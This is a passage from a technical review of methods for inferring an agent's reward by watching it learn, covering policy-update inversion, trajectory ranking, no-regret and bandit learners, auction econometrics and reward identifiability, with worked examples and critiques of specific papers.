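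The paper does not make clear which rule the learner in the experiments followed. The learner's high score suggests that it used returns, because a learner using only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer a square that leads toward the goal over one with the same reward that leads away from it. If so, the recovered quantity is closer to the value of entering a square, averaged over the policies the learner had during training, than to the square's own reward.

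An agent trained on such values in the same grid would still head for the goal, because squares nearer the goal have higher values. Retraining in that grid therefore cannot distinguish values from rewards. Moving the goal would reveal the difference, because squares on the old route would keep their high values even though the learner never received a reward there.

### The printed loss

The loss function for the reward network has problems of its own. As printed, it is

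$$\sum \Big(r_\phi(s_{t+1})\, \nabla \hat\pi_k(a_t|s_t)\, \gamma^t - (\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k)\Big)$$

The loss as written lacks a square, so it does not penalise errors in both directions. The observer could lower it indefinitely by making the predicted rewards ever larger or smaller. The terms are also vectors, so their sum is not a single number to minimise. The experiments must have used some other form, probably a squared error.

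The printed formula also omits the learning rate and the logarithm, which would affect the recovered reward if the code followed it. Omitting the learning rate changes only the scale. At the published rate of 0.00075, a reward of 20 would come out as 0.015. Omitting the logarithm has a larger effect. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the observer would recover the reward divided by the action's probability. The same reward would look nine times as large after an action with probability 0.1 as after one with probability 0.9.

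Even a squared version compares the effect of one state-action pair with a change that hundreds of pairs produced together. The best prediction for a single pair is positive if the policy moved towards the action and negative if it moved away. The network therefore learns roughly how much the learner came to favour the moves into each square, which is related to the reward but different from it.

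A loss that matched standard REINFORCE would add up the predicted updates across a bundle before comparing them with the observed change:

$$\sum_k \left\| \psi_{k+1} - \psi_k - \alpha \sum_{(i,t) \in b_k} \gamma^t\, \hat G_{i,t}\, \nabla \ln \hat\pi_k(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t}) \right\|^2, \qquad \hat G_{i,t} = \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{u-t} r_\phi(s_{i,u+1})$$

Here $i$ indexes the trajectories in bundle $b_k$. The observer can calculate $\hat G$ because it sees the rest of every trajectory. This is LOGEL's least-squares problem with a network in place of the weighted sum.

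### Results on the seven-by-seven grid

Sivakumar and colleagues used 333 bundles of 15-step trajectories for the grid test. The learner's policy network had two layers with 16 hidden units, and the reward network had two layers with 20. The goal and the squares on the best route stood out in the recovered reward map. Agents trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, compared with 57.5 for agents trained on the true reward.

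Those scores are close to the maximum. The goal is 12 moves from the start, so an agent that lost 2 points on each of the 11 squares along the way, then collected 20 points on each of the last four steps, would score 58. This assumes that the agent can collect the goal's reward repeatedly, which fits the published scores, though the paper does not state it.

Under the same interpretation, an agent that knew only where the goal was and chose a direct route at random would score about 41.5 if each square deducted 3.5 points on average. A score of 57.8 therefore suggests that the observer also learned which squares deducted fewer points, or at least which ones the learner came to prefer.

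The researchers also varied the network that the observer used for cloning, while the learner's own network stayed the same.

| Observer's cloning network | Average score of retrained agents |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units (same as the learner) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| 2 layers, 24 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 hidden units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 hidden units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
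| 5 layers, 16 hidden units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

Performance drops by 11 points from 24 to 32 hidden units but does not drop from 16 to 24, and five layers do better than three. The size of the mismatch cannot fully explain these results, although Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some mismatch but suffers from large ones. The larger networks may have needed different training settings.

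The researchers repeated the analysis with only the first 50 bundles, or 750 trajectories, to see whether the observer could infer the reward early. They report that the shape of the reward begins to appear, which they show with a colour map. They give no retraining score, so it is unclear how useful the early estimate would be.

Estimates from ten trainings of the reward network differ most where the learner seldom went. Their spread probably understates the uncertainty everywhere, because it reflects only random variation between training runs. Another learner with the same reward would have produced different trajectories, and a fault in the clones or the loss would affect all ten networks alike.

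All these results come from one small grid, and the paper does not compare its method with LOGEL or the method of Jacq and colleagues. The grid also does not test the main argument for a reward network. It has only 49 squares, so the observer could give LOGEL one feature per square, and the weighted sum could then represent any reward that depends only on the square. A network's advantage should appear in environments with too many states to list.

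### Aligning the clone's parameters with the learner's

Both LOGEL and the reward network treat a change in the clone's parameters as the learner's own step. This is justified only if the clone's parameters correspond to the learner's.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the observer's clone uses the parameter $c = \theta/2$, where $\theta$ is the learner's parameter. The clone can still match every policy perfectly. When the learner moves from 0 to 0.1, the clone moves from 0 to 0.05, and the Jacobian for $c$ is 0.5 instead of 0.25. The observer calculates a weight of $0.05/(0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.5$, a quarter of the true value.

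With one feature, this is only an error of scale. But suppose the learner has one parameter for each of two states, with a reward of 2 in both, and the clone's first parameter is half the learner's while its second is the same. The observer then recovers rewards of 0.5 and 2 and concludes that the learner cares much more about the second state. The observer could not detect the mistake with more data, because the cloned policies are already exact.

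Neural networks allow many such mismatches. An observer can renumber the hidden units without changing any action probability. The same is true of tripling the weights into a unit and dividing the weights out of it by three, at least with the common ReLU activation that Sivakumar and colleagues use. A weight out of the unit could therefore fall from 3 to 1 between two clones even though the learner had learned nothing.

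LOGEL's guarantees for cloning rely on *identifiability*, meaning that only one set of parameters produces a given policy. A reviewer of the paper by Ramponi and colleagues pointed out that neural networks very likely violate this. Another reviewer asked whether the observer must know the structure of the learner's policy, and accepted the reply that it need not. The algorithm ran without that knowledge in the driving test, but the equation $\Delta_t = \alpha_t\nabla\psi_t\,\omega$ may then not hold for the clone.

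Sivakumar and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each clone from the previous one's weights and using only the last layer. The last layer turns the hidden units' outputs into action probabilities. If those outputs stay the same from one clone to the next, a change in the last layer's weights reflects a change in behaviour, apart from a shift common to all actions. Leaving out the earlier layers also excludes the many combinations of their weights that could have produced the same policy.

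Neither measure aligns the clone with the learner. The earlier layers still change between clones, so the same last-layer weight may act on a different hidden signal. The learner also updates all its layers, and the observer misses any of that learning that the clone captures in its earlier layers.

The good results with 8 and 24 hidden units are therefore surprising, because these clones' weights don't correspond one-to-one with the learner's. A likely explanation is that using different parameters preserves the direction of a change in behaviour better than its size. When a small step makes an action more likely, the clone's weights, taken together, move in a direction that raises that action's probability, whatever the network's structure. The observer can then tell which moves the learner came to favour, which may be enough to find a good route through a small grid, but estimates of the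 rewards' relative sizes are much less reliable.

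## Methods that assume only that the agent improves or converges

Inverting an update works only if the observer knows which update the learner makes. An observer who doesn't know can assume something weaker, for example that later attempts are generally better than earlier ones, or that mistakes eventually become rare. These assumptions hold for many more learners, but the observer can usually infer less about the reward from them.

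### Ranking trajectories by time

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Ramponi and colleagues compared with LOGEL, needs only a ranking of the trajectories. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ so that the better trajectory in each pair has the higher total reward. They minimise

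$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \ln\left(1 + e^{\hat J(\tau_i) - \hat J(\tau_j)}\right)$$

where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher, and $\hat J(\tau)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r_\theta(s)$ over the states in a trajectory. Each term is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability that $\tau_j$ is the better of the two. If the predicted totals are 1 for the worse trajectory and 3 for the better one, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are the other way round, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so it loses to any reward that orders the pairs correctly.

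The method needs only states, not actions. It also gets many training examples from a few trajectories by comparing short pieces of them. For their simulated robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces and labelled each pair by the ranks of the trajectories it came from.

In most of the experiments, the ranking came from the true returns. To test whether time order could replace it, Brown and colleagues sorted the same robot trajectories by when the learner, a PPO agent, had produced them. Agents trained with the time-based ranking mostly did about as well as those trained with the true ranking. They also beat two imitation methods in every comparison except one of the two with Ant.

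The experiments used more information than the ranking. Brown and colleagues selected the trajectories by their true returns. For Hopper, for example, they took the worst 9, 12 or 18. An observer who cannot see the rewards could not do this, but could take the earliest trajectories instead. The new agents also received the simulator's standard penalty for forceful movements, though that penalty alone did not teach the robots to move forward.

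Ranking by time goes wrong whenever the learner has a setback. In a separate test with nine Hopper trajectories, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbours in the true ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, or about five of the 36. Small fluctuations between neighbours would stay within this limit. But if the seventh trajectory scored below all the earlier ones, ranking by time would get six pairs wrong. The limit may be less strict elsewhere. When they used rankings from online workers for eight Atari games, between 12% and 37% of the pairs were wrong, yet the new agents still outperformed the best demonstration in five games.

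An observer that ignores how the learner updates loses the information in the size of each change. A ranking shows that the tenth trajectory is better than the fifth but not by how much, and multiplying a correct reward by ten improves the fit. The observer may also credit anything that happens to increase as the learner improves. In the video game Pong, even with the true ranking, the recovered reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. A model of the update would at least let the observer check whether a reward for long games could have produced the changes in the learner's policy.

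### What a no-regret learner reveals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can prove about the reward if it knows only that the learner performs well on average. In the simplest version there is one state, and the learner repeatedly chooses an action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it $f(T)$-no-regret if

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^T R^*(a) - \sum_{t=1}^T R^*(a_t) \le f(T)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. Before each of the learner's actions, the observer predicts a reward function. Its error in that round is the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the action that looks best under the prediction.

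The observer can keep its total error low simply by predicting a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for every other action. Its error in each round then equals the learner's shortfall in the previous round. The observer has to guess in the first round, which adds at most 1 to the total if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total error is therefore at most $1 + f(T)$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, that is 101 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round.

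The observer therefore does almost as well as the learner, but only by copying it, since the predicted reward just restates the learner's last action.

For environments with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a bound of $|\mathcal{S}| + f(T)$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and say the same proof covers it. The bound appears to need the further condition that an early mistake does limited damage. Suppose the first move leads either to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a room that gives none, and neither room has an exit. A learner that enters the rewarding room at once has no regret. The observer must make its first prediction before seeing any move. If it guesses the wrong room, a policy that follows its predictions gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so the error grows with $T$.

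### Why the sizes of preferences stay hidden

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no strategy can recover the sizes of the rewards from every no-regret learner. Their proof uses a learner that always plays the first action. With two actions, this learner has zero regret under rewards of (1, 0) and under rewards of (0.5, 0.5), so the observer sees the same behaviour in both cases. The two reward vectors are about 0.71 apart, so any prediction is at least 0.35 away from one of them. This error recurs in every round, so the total error grows in proportion to $T$.

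This learner never explores. It would be a bad general algorithm, because it would have high regret whenever another action was better. But the proof requires low regret only under the actual reward, which the learner would have if it started with the best action, through luck or prior knowledge.

The problem remains for learners that do explore. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that picks actions at random for a number of rounds proportional to $T^{2/3}$, then commits to the action with the highest average reward. Its regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ whatever the rewards are. With $T = 10{,}000$, it might explore for about 460 rounds and then repeat one action 9,540 times. The observer can see which action had the highest average reward, but the record looks the same whether that average beat the next best by 0.1 or by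 0.5.

### Averaging the behaviour of a Boltzmann learner

An observer can recover the sizes of rewards if the learner keeps trying worse actions at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy. In each round it chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \hat R_t(a))$, where $\hat R_t$ is its current estimate of the rewards and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature in the soft updates. They assume that the total error in $\hat R_t$ over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$. Because $\beta$ is fixed, even a fully trained learner keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, so in general it is not a no-regret learner.

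The observer pools everything it has seen. It calculates the share $p_t(a)$ of past rounds in which the learner took each action, then treats these shares as if they were the final policy:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \ln p_t(a')\right) + \frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\sigma$ is the sum of their rewards. The observer has to know $\sigma$ or choose a value for it, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change a Boltzmann policy.

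Pooling mixes early and late policies, but if the learner converges, its early behaviour makes up a shrinking share of the data. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta$ is 2. The learner chooses evenly between them for its first 100 rounds and then takes the better action 88% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, it has taken the better action about 84% of the time overall, which implies a reward difference of 0.84. After 10,000 rounds, the estimated difference is 0.98. These figures ignore chance variation.

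The guarantee covers both sources of error, and it applies once the learner has tried every action. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, the observer's estimate after $n$ rounds satisfies

$$\max_a \big|R_{n+1}(a) - R^*(a)\big| \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}} + \frac{f(n)}{n}\right), \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{2(T-1)|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon}$$

where $f$ bounds the learner's accumulated errors. The term with the square root comes from chance variation in the learner's choices, and the term with $f$ comes from its early misjudgements. If $f(n)$ is $\sqrt n$, both terms shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so the observer's errors added up over $T$ rounds grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

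The factor $1/\kappa$ can make this guarantee very weak, where $\kappa$ is the smallest probability of any action in either the pooled data or the final policy. In the example with $\beta = 2$, $\kappa$ is about 0.12, and the sampling part of the bound falls below the true reward difference of 1 after about 1,700 rounds. With $\beta = 10$ (the temperature of 0.1 considered earlier), the worse action is so rare that this takes about a billion rounds.

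Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with very many actions could take a long time to try them all, and the guarantee does not cover the observer's estimates until then.

When there are several states, the observer applies the same formula in each state and recovers the value of each action, including its future consequences. The observer would still need to know how the environment works to turn these values into rewards. The bound gives less weight to states that the learner has rarely visited, so the estimates for those states may be poor even when the total error is low.

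### Which cases are still open

The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues depend on what the observer is trying to match.

| Target | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Proved | Conjectured |
| Boltzmann policy under the true reward | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Sizes of rewards or action values | Impossible | Proved |

For a Boltzmann learner, the hardest target is proved but the easiest is not, which looks odd. In the one-state case, a short argument seems to close much of the gap. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, the action that looks best is at most $2e$ worse than the best one, and each action's log-probability under the Boltzmann policy is off by at most $2\beta e$. The proved bound on reward errors therefore limits the other two errors as well, with the same growth in $T$ once the learner has tried every action.

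Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the error in matching the one-state Boltzmann policy can be as low as order $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$. This bound would improve the constant by removing $1/\kappa$, so it would remain useful when some actions are rare.

### Learners with a known exploration rule

Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the learner explores. They point out that Stuart Russell's 1998 paper, which introduced inverse reinforcement learning, already asked about observation "during, rather than after, learning". They study a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, that give random rewards. There is only one state, and each arm's average reward is fixed.

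One standard learner uses an upper-confidence-bound rule. For each arm it adds a bonus for uncertainty to the average reward so far, then pulls the arm with the highest total. If it has pulled an arm $n$ times, the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

An arm the learner has rarely pulled has a large bonus, so the learner eventually tries it again. Each pull shrinks the bonus, until another arm has a higher total.

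The observer looks for the last time the learner pulled a worse arm before going back to its favourite. The worse arm had the higher total (average reward plus bonus) just before that pull, and the favourite had the higher total by the time the learner went back. The two totals must therefore have been nearly equal in between, so the difference between the average rewards was close to the difference between the bonuses. The observer can calculate the bonuses from the number of pulls alone.

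Suppose $T$ is 10,000 and the learner has pulled one arm 200 times and the other 9,800 times, with the last switch near the end. The bonuses are 0.303 and 0.043, so the less-used arm is worse by about 0.26. If the learner had pulled that arm 800 times, the estimated difference would be about 0.11.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, which covers every no-regret learner, including those whose exploration doesn't depend on the difference in average reward between arms. A learner that explores for a fixed period and then commits would pull a slightly worse arm as often as a terrible one. An upper-confidence-bound learner keeps returning to an arm until its bonus no longer makes up for its lower average, so the number of pulls depends on the difference. The observer can use the pulls to infer the difference only because it knows the learner's rule in advance.

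If the observer knows the form of the bonus but not its constant, it can still recover the differences up to a common scale. For example, it could conclude that one arm falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

### How accurate the bandit estimates are

Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error in an arm's reward is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n\sqrt{K})}{n}}$$

where $n$ is now the expected number of pulls of that arm and $K$ is the number of arms. They also prove that, for some possible rewards, no method can achieve an error below $1/(16\sqrt n)$. The reason is that even an observer who saw every reward would have only about $n$ random samples from the arm. Hiding the rewards therefore costs the observer surprisingly little, at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

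The difficulty is that a good learner rarely pulls bad arms. Under the standard rule, the number of these pulls, $n$, grows only with the logarithm of $T$. To halve the error, the observer needs four times as many pulls, which means raising $T$ to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to $10^{16}$.

An observer can estimate rewards more accurately when the learner explores more. Guo and colleagues replace $\ln T$ in the bonus with $(T^\alpha - 1)/\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more exploration. At $T = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the new term is 36, compared with 9.2 for $\ln T$, so the learner pulls a worse arm about four times as often and incurs about four times the regret. In their simulations with two arms, doubling the learner's regret roughly halved the observer's squared error. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the learner pulled them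 least.

One application is reusing old experiments. Researchers looking for the charging protocol that gives a battery the longest life may use a bandit algorithm to choose each test. Someone who sees only the order of the tests could then estimate the lifetimes under the other protocols without repeating the tests. Guo and colleagues tried this with 20 protocols, simulating lifetimes from a mixture of real measurements and a physical model, and the estimates improved as the record grew longer. They did not test it on actual laboratory records.

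### Randomised learners

A learner that follows the upper-confidence-bound rule always picks the same arm given the same data, but many other learners randomise. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a plausible average reward for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover what such a learner believes about the differences between arms, which may not be the true differences.

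Thompson sampling has no simple formula for the probability of each choice, so they use a family of learners that approximates it. The probability of pulling arm $a$ is

$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - c}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate of the arm's reward, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, and $c$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The function $v$ rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution. If the observer knows $q_a$, it can reverse $v$, multiply by $\sigma_a$ and compare two arms. The threshold then cancels, leaving the difference between the learner's two estimates.

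The observer can calculate $\sigma_a$ from the number of pulls if it knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. It doesn't need to know the learner's exact algorithm, because Petriconi and colleagues bound the extra error when the learner only resembles the assumed family.

The inversion becomes unreliable as the learner settles on one arm. Suppose there are two arms, both with an uncertainty of 0.1, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the learner pulls the worse arm 10% of the time, the believed difference is 0.256, and an observer who estimates the probability as 9.5% infers 0.262. If the learner pulls the worse arm 1% of the time, the believed difference is 0.465, and an observer who estimates 0.5% infers 0.515. Both observers underestimate the probability by half a percentage point, but the resulting error in the inferred difference is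 more than eight times as large in the second case.

Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than its most-pulled one and both arms have at least a minimum probability of being picked. In their test on Thompson sampling and two other randomised learners, the minimum was 0.4, so the learner had to be almost equally likely to pick either arm. They gave the observer the exact probabilities. When the observer instead had to estimate them from counts, the learner kept its policy fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices.

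The main error measure used by Petriconi and colleagues divides the total error on usable rounds by the number of all rounds, so it falls towards zero as usable rounds become rare. They report that the average error on usable rounds alone levelled off in their test.

### Discarding the early behaviour

Another approach is to ignore the agent's exploration. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) proposes two-phase suffix imitation, in which the observer discards an initial period and imitates only the agent's behavior after it.

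The setting is a contextual bandit, where the available arms and their features change from round to round. For example, a viewer might be offered different films every evening, each described by its length and amount of suspense. The expected reward of an arm is a weighted sum of its $d$ features, $\langle x_a, \theta^* \rangle$, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. The observer sees the features and the viewer's choices, but not how much the viewer enjoyed each film.

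Given a record of $N$ rounds, the observer discards the first $T(N)$. In the $L$ rounds that remain, it looks for weights $\tilde\theta$ whose favourite arm disagrees with the learner's choice as seldom as possible:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=T(N)+1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi_\theta(A_t, X_t) \ne \hat a_t\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A_t, X_t)$ is the arm with the highest weighted sum in round $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the arm the learner chose, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two arms differ and 0 otherwise.

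The guarantee rests on the assumption that after the cut the learner picks a wrong arm with probability at most $\eta$, which must be below one half, whatever the context. Consider a context in which the observer's policy $\pi$ is wrong. The learner picks the best arm there with probability at least $1 - \eta$ and the observer's arm with probability at most $\eta$. The observer therefore disagrees with the learner more often than the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would, by at least $1 - 2\eta$. Averaged over contexts, this gives

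$$R_{\text{noisy}}(\pi) - R_{\text{noisy}}(\pi^*) \ge (1 - 2\eta)\,R(\pi)$$

where $R_{\text{noisy}}$ is the rate of disagreement with the learner and $R$ is the rate of truly wrong choices. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the observer disagrees with the learner 4 percentage points more often than the optimal policy would, it makes a wrong choice in at most 5% of contexts. With $\eta$ at 0.4 the limit is 20%.

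Kong and colleagues combine this with a standard bound on how far disagreement in a sample can differ from disagreement in general. With $K$ arms, the resulting loss of expected reward is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d \ln K \ln L + \ln(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails.

### Where to make the cut

A later cut lowers $\eta$ but leaves fewer rounds to learn from. The table uses invented error rates for a record of 10,000 rounds and leaves out constants and logarithms.

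| Rounds discarded | Learner's error rate after the cut | Relative size of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 9,000 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

In this example, discarding half the record is better than discarding very little or almost all of it. Kong and colleagues let the cut depend on $N$ and require it to be late enough for $\eta$ to fall below one half. An observer cannot check this directly because it does not know which arm is best. The observer could look for when the learner's choices in similar contexts stop changing, but a learner may also settle on a bad habit.

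Kong and colleagues say that standard no-regret learners satisfy their assumption, since each mistake adds at least some minimum amount of regret and total regret is limited. But this only limits the average number of mistakes, while the assumption limits the chance of a mistake in every round after the cut. A learner that chose at random in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could have very low regret and still break the assumption each time. Such rare mistakes would barely affect the fit, so a condition on the average number of mistakes would probably be enough for the proof.

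The main result is that the observer's loss shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt N$, which matches the rate for a learner that sees the rewards. Kong and colleagues also report that in their experiments, the observer's error in estimating the weights fell to a level comparable to that of a learner with full access to the rewards. The observer can do this without seeing the rewards because the learner has already used them to work out which arms are best, and the observer can infer this from the learner's choices.

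Suffix imitation discards all the evidence from exploration, but it still recovers more than the best action because the contexts vary. If a viewer prefers a thriller to a comedy only when the thriller is less than half an hour longer, an observer can infer how much extra length the viewer will accept for the added suspense. The choices don't show how strong the preferences are overall, because doubling every weight would leave all the choices the same. In a bandit with fixed arms, the late record would consist of one arm repeated, so the observer would learn only which arm is the favourite.

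Discarding early rounds could also help the averaging estimator for Boltzmann learners. In the example above, dropping the first 100 rounds would remove the bias entirely, whereas pooling takes thousands of rounds to dilute it.

### Values consistent with low regret in auctions

Economists had worked on a version of this problem before computer scientists named it in 2019. A search engine sells advertising space through a rapid series of auctions. Each advertiser bids an amount per click but keeps the value of a click to itself private. Economists usually infer this value by assuming bidders have reached an equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response to the others. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret.

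They ask which values would make a bidder's record reasonable. A value $v$ is consistent with an average regret of $\epsilon$ if no fixed bid $b'$ would have done better by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T U(b_t; v) \ge \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T U(b'; v) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } b'$$

where $U$ is the value of the clicks minus the payment, given the other bids in that auction. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs $(v, \epsilon)$ that satisfy this condition the *rationalizable set*.

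Suppose an advertiser received 100 clicks for \$60. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for \$90, and a lower one 70 clicks for \$30. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks from the higher bid were worth at most the extra \$30, so a click is worth at most \$1.50. The 30 clicks it would have lost with the lower bid were worth at least the \$30 it would have saved, so a click is worth at least \$1. If the observer allows a total regret of \$3, the range widens to between \$0.90 and \$1.65.

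Each alternative bid adds one linear constraint of this kind, so the rationalizable set is convex and fairly easy to compute. The observer does not have to specify the bidder's learning algorithm.

This approach gives a numerical range for the value even if the bidder always bids the same amount. The observer knows the auction rules, the other bids and the chance of a click, so it can calculate what every alternative bid would have won and cost. The only unknown part of the reward is a single number. This is consistent with the result that a learner who always plays one action reveals only its favourite, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow the reward of every unplayed action to be anything.

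The weaker assumption also requires little extra data. With $N$ auctions and modest smoothness conditions, the estimated set converges to the true one at a rate of $(\ln N / N)^{1/3}$. An earlier method that assumed equilibrium converged at a rate of $N^{-1/3}$, which is faster only by a logarithmic factor.

An observer who wants a single estimate can take the value with the lowest regret. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) does this by trying every whole number from 1 to 60 as the bidder's value. According to *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), the shape of the set generally depends on the parameters of the bidder's learning algorithm, so an analyst could use it to estimate the algorithm as well as the value.

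Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to auction data from Microsoft. They estimate that advertisers typically bid well below what a click is worth to them, commonly by as much as 40%. For some of each advertiser's listings, they could find a value per click that left almost no regret, as one would expect if the advertiser had finished learning. For most listings, regret was well above zero under any value, which they take as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. But regret would also be high if an advertiser wanted something other than profitable clicks, such as keeping a competitor off the page, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from regret alone.

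## Which rewards the data can tell apart

Two different goals can fit an advertiser's regret equally well, and watching more auctions might never show which is right. A reward is *identifiable* if no other reward function fits everything an observer could record. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable if several functions fit equally well even with unlimited data. They compare data sources by which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged, and uses of a recovered reward by which changes leave the result unchanged. An observer who wants only the best policy for the same environment can ignore any change that keeps that policy best, but such changes often matter when predicting behaviour in a new environment.

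### Five ambiguities

To separate ambiguity from estimation error, we first assume that the observer knows the learner's exact policies, its update rule, and how the environment works. Even with this knowledge, five kinds of change to the reward can go undetected.

Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest change that can leave the ranking of policies the same. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 3 to every reward raises every policy's return by 30, so the differences between policies don't change. But the constant can change the ranking if the agent can affect when an episode ends. If a robot loses a point at every step and the task stops when it falls, it does best to fall at once. With 3 points added to every step, it gains 2 points per step instead, so it has a reason to stay upright.

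Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking of policies. Whether the observer can detect the scaling depends on what it knows about the learner's temperature or learning rate.

In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, setting the potential $f$ to 30 in every state adds $30 - 0.9 \times 30 = 3$ to every reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves that positive scaling and shaping preserve the optimal policies in any environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may make a poor policy look best.

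States that the learner never visits add further ambiguity. If the learner discovers rewards only by collecting them, a reward in a room it never enters cannot affect its updates, so the observer can assign that room any reward. A learner that plans with a full map of the rewards is different because its Q-values account for rewards in rooms it could enter but has not.

Finally, some features do not depend on what the learner does. A film viewer might enjoy every film 2 points more on rainy evenings. The choice of film does not affect the weather, so this bonus adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy, and the viewer's choices cannot reveal it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) call such a variable exogenous in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that it leaves the reward unidentifiable however many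 experts the observer watches, even if the variable follows different patterns in the experts' environments.

### Why more updates do not remove shaping

Over an endless trajectory, all the shaping terms cancel except the first, $f(s_0)$. The expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under the shaped reward is therefore

$$\bar J(\theta) = J(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[f(s_0)]$$

The learner's policy does not affect the state it starts in, so the added term is the same for every $\theta$ and its gradient is zero. If two learners have the same initial parameters and learning rates and follow exact gradients, they therefore take the same first step, even if one is trained on the original reward and the other on the shaped reward. Their parameters still match after that step, so they also take the same second step, and so on for the rest of training.

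The argument for soft policy improvements is similar. If $Q$ is the soft Q-function for the original reward, then $Q + f$ satisfies the corresponding equation for the shaped reward:

$$r(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a') + f(s') - \alpha \ln \pi(a'|s')\big] = Q(s,a) + f(s)$$

The two terms in $f(s')$ cancel, so the soft update multiplies the weight of every action in a state by the same factor, $e^{f(s)/\alpha}$. This factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Jacq and colleagues prove that the next policy is the same under both rewards, so every later policy is too.

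Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The seven-by-seven grid has 49 squares and three moves, so the reward function has 147 values, one for each move in each square. The policy after an update provides only 98 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 49 unknowns, one for each value of $f$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this count for an expert with a fixed policy.

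A second update supplies another 98 numbers, but the observer could have predicted them all, because every reward that fits the first exact soft update leads to the same second update. Later updates are useful in practice because they help the observer average out noise and they bring the learner to new states, but the observer still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

One exact policy-gradient step can be just as informative if the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state and the learner visits every state. The observer can then work out from the step how much better each action is than the policy's average, which determines the reward up to shaping. If the policy has fewer parameters, the observer may need several steps.

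### What a learner reveals that an optimal expert does not

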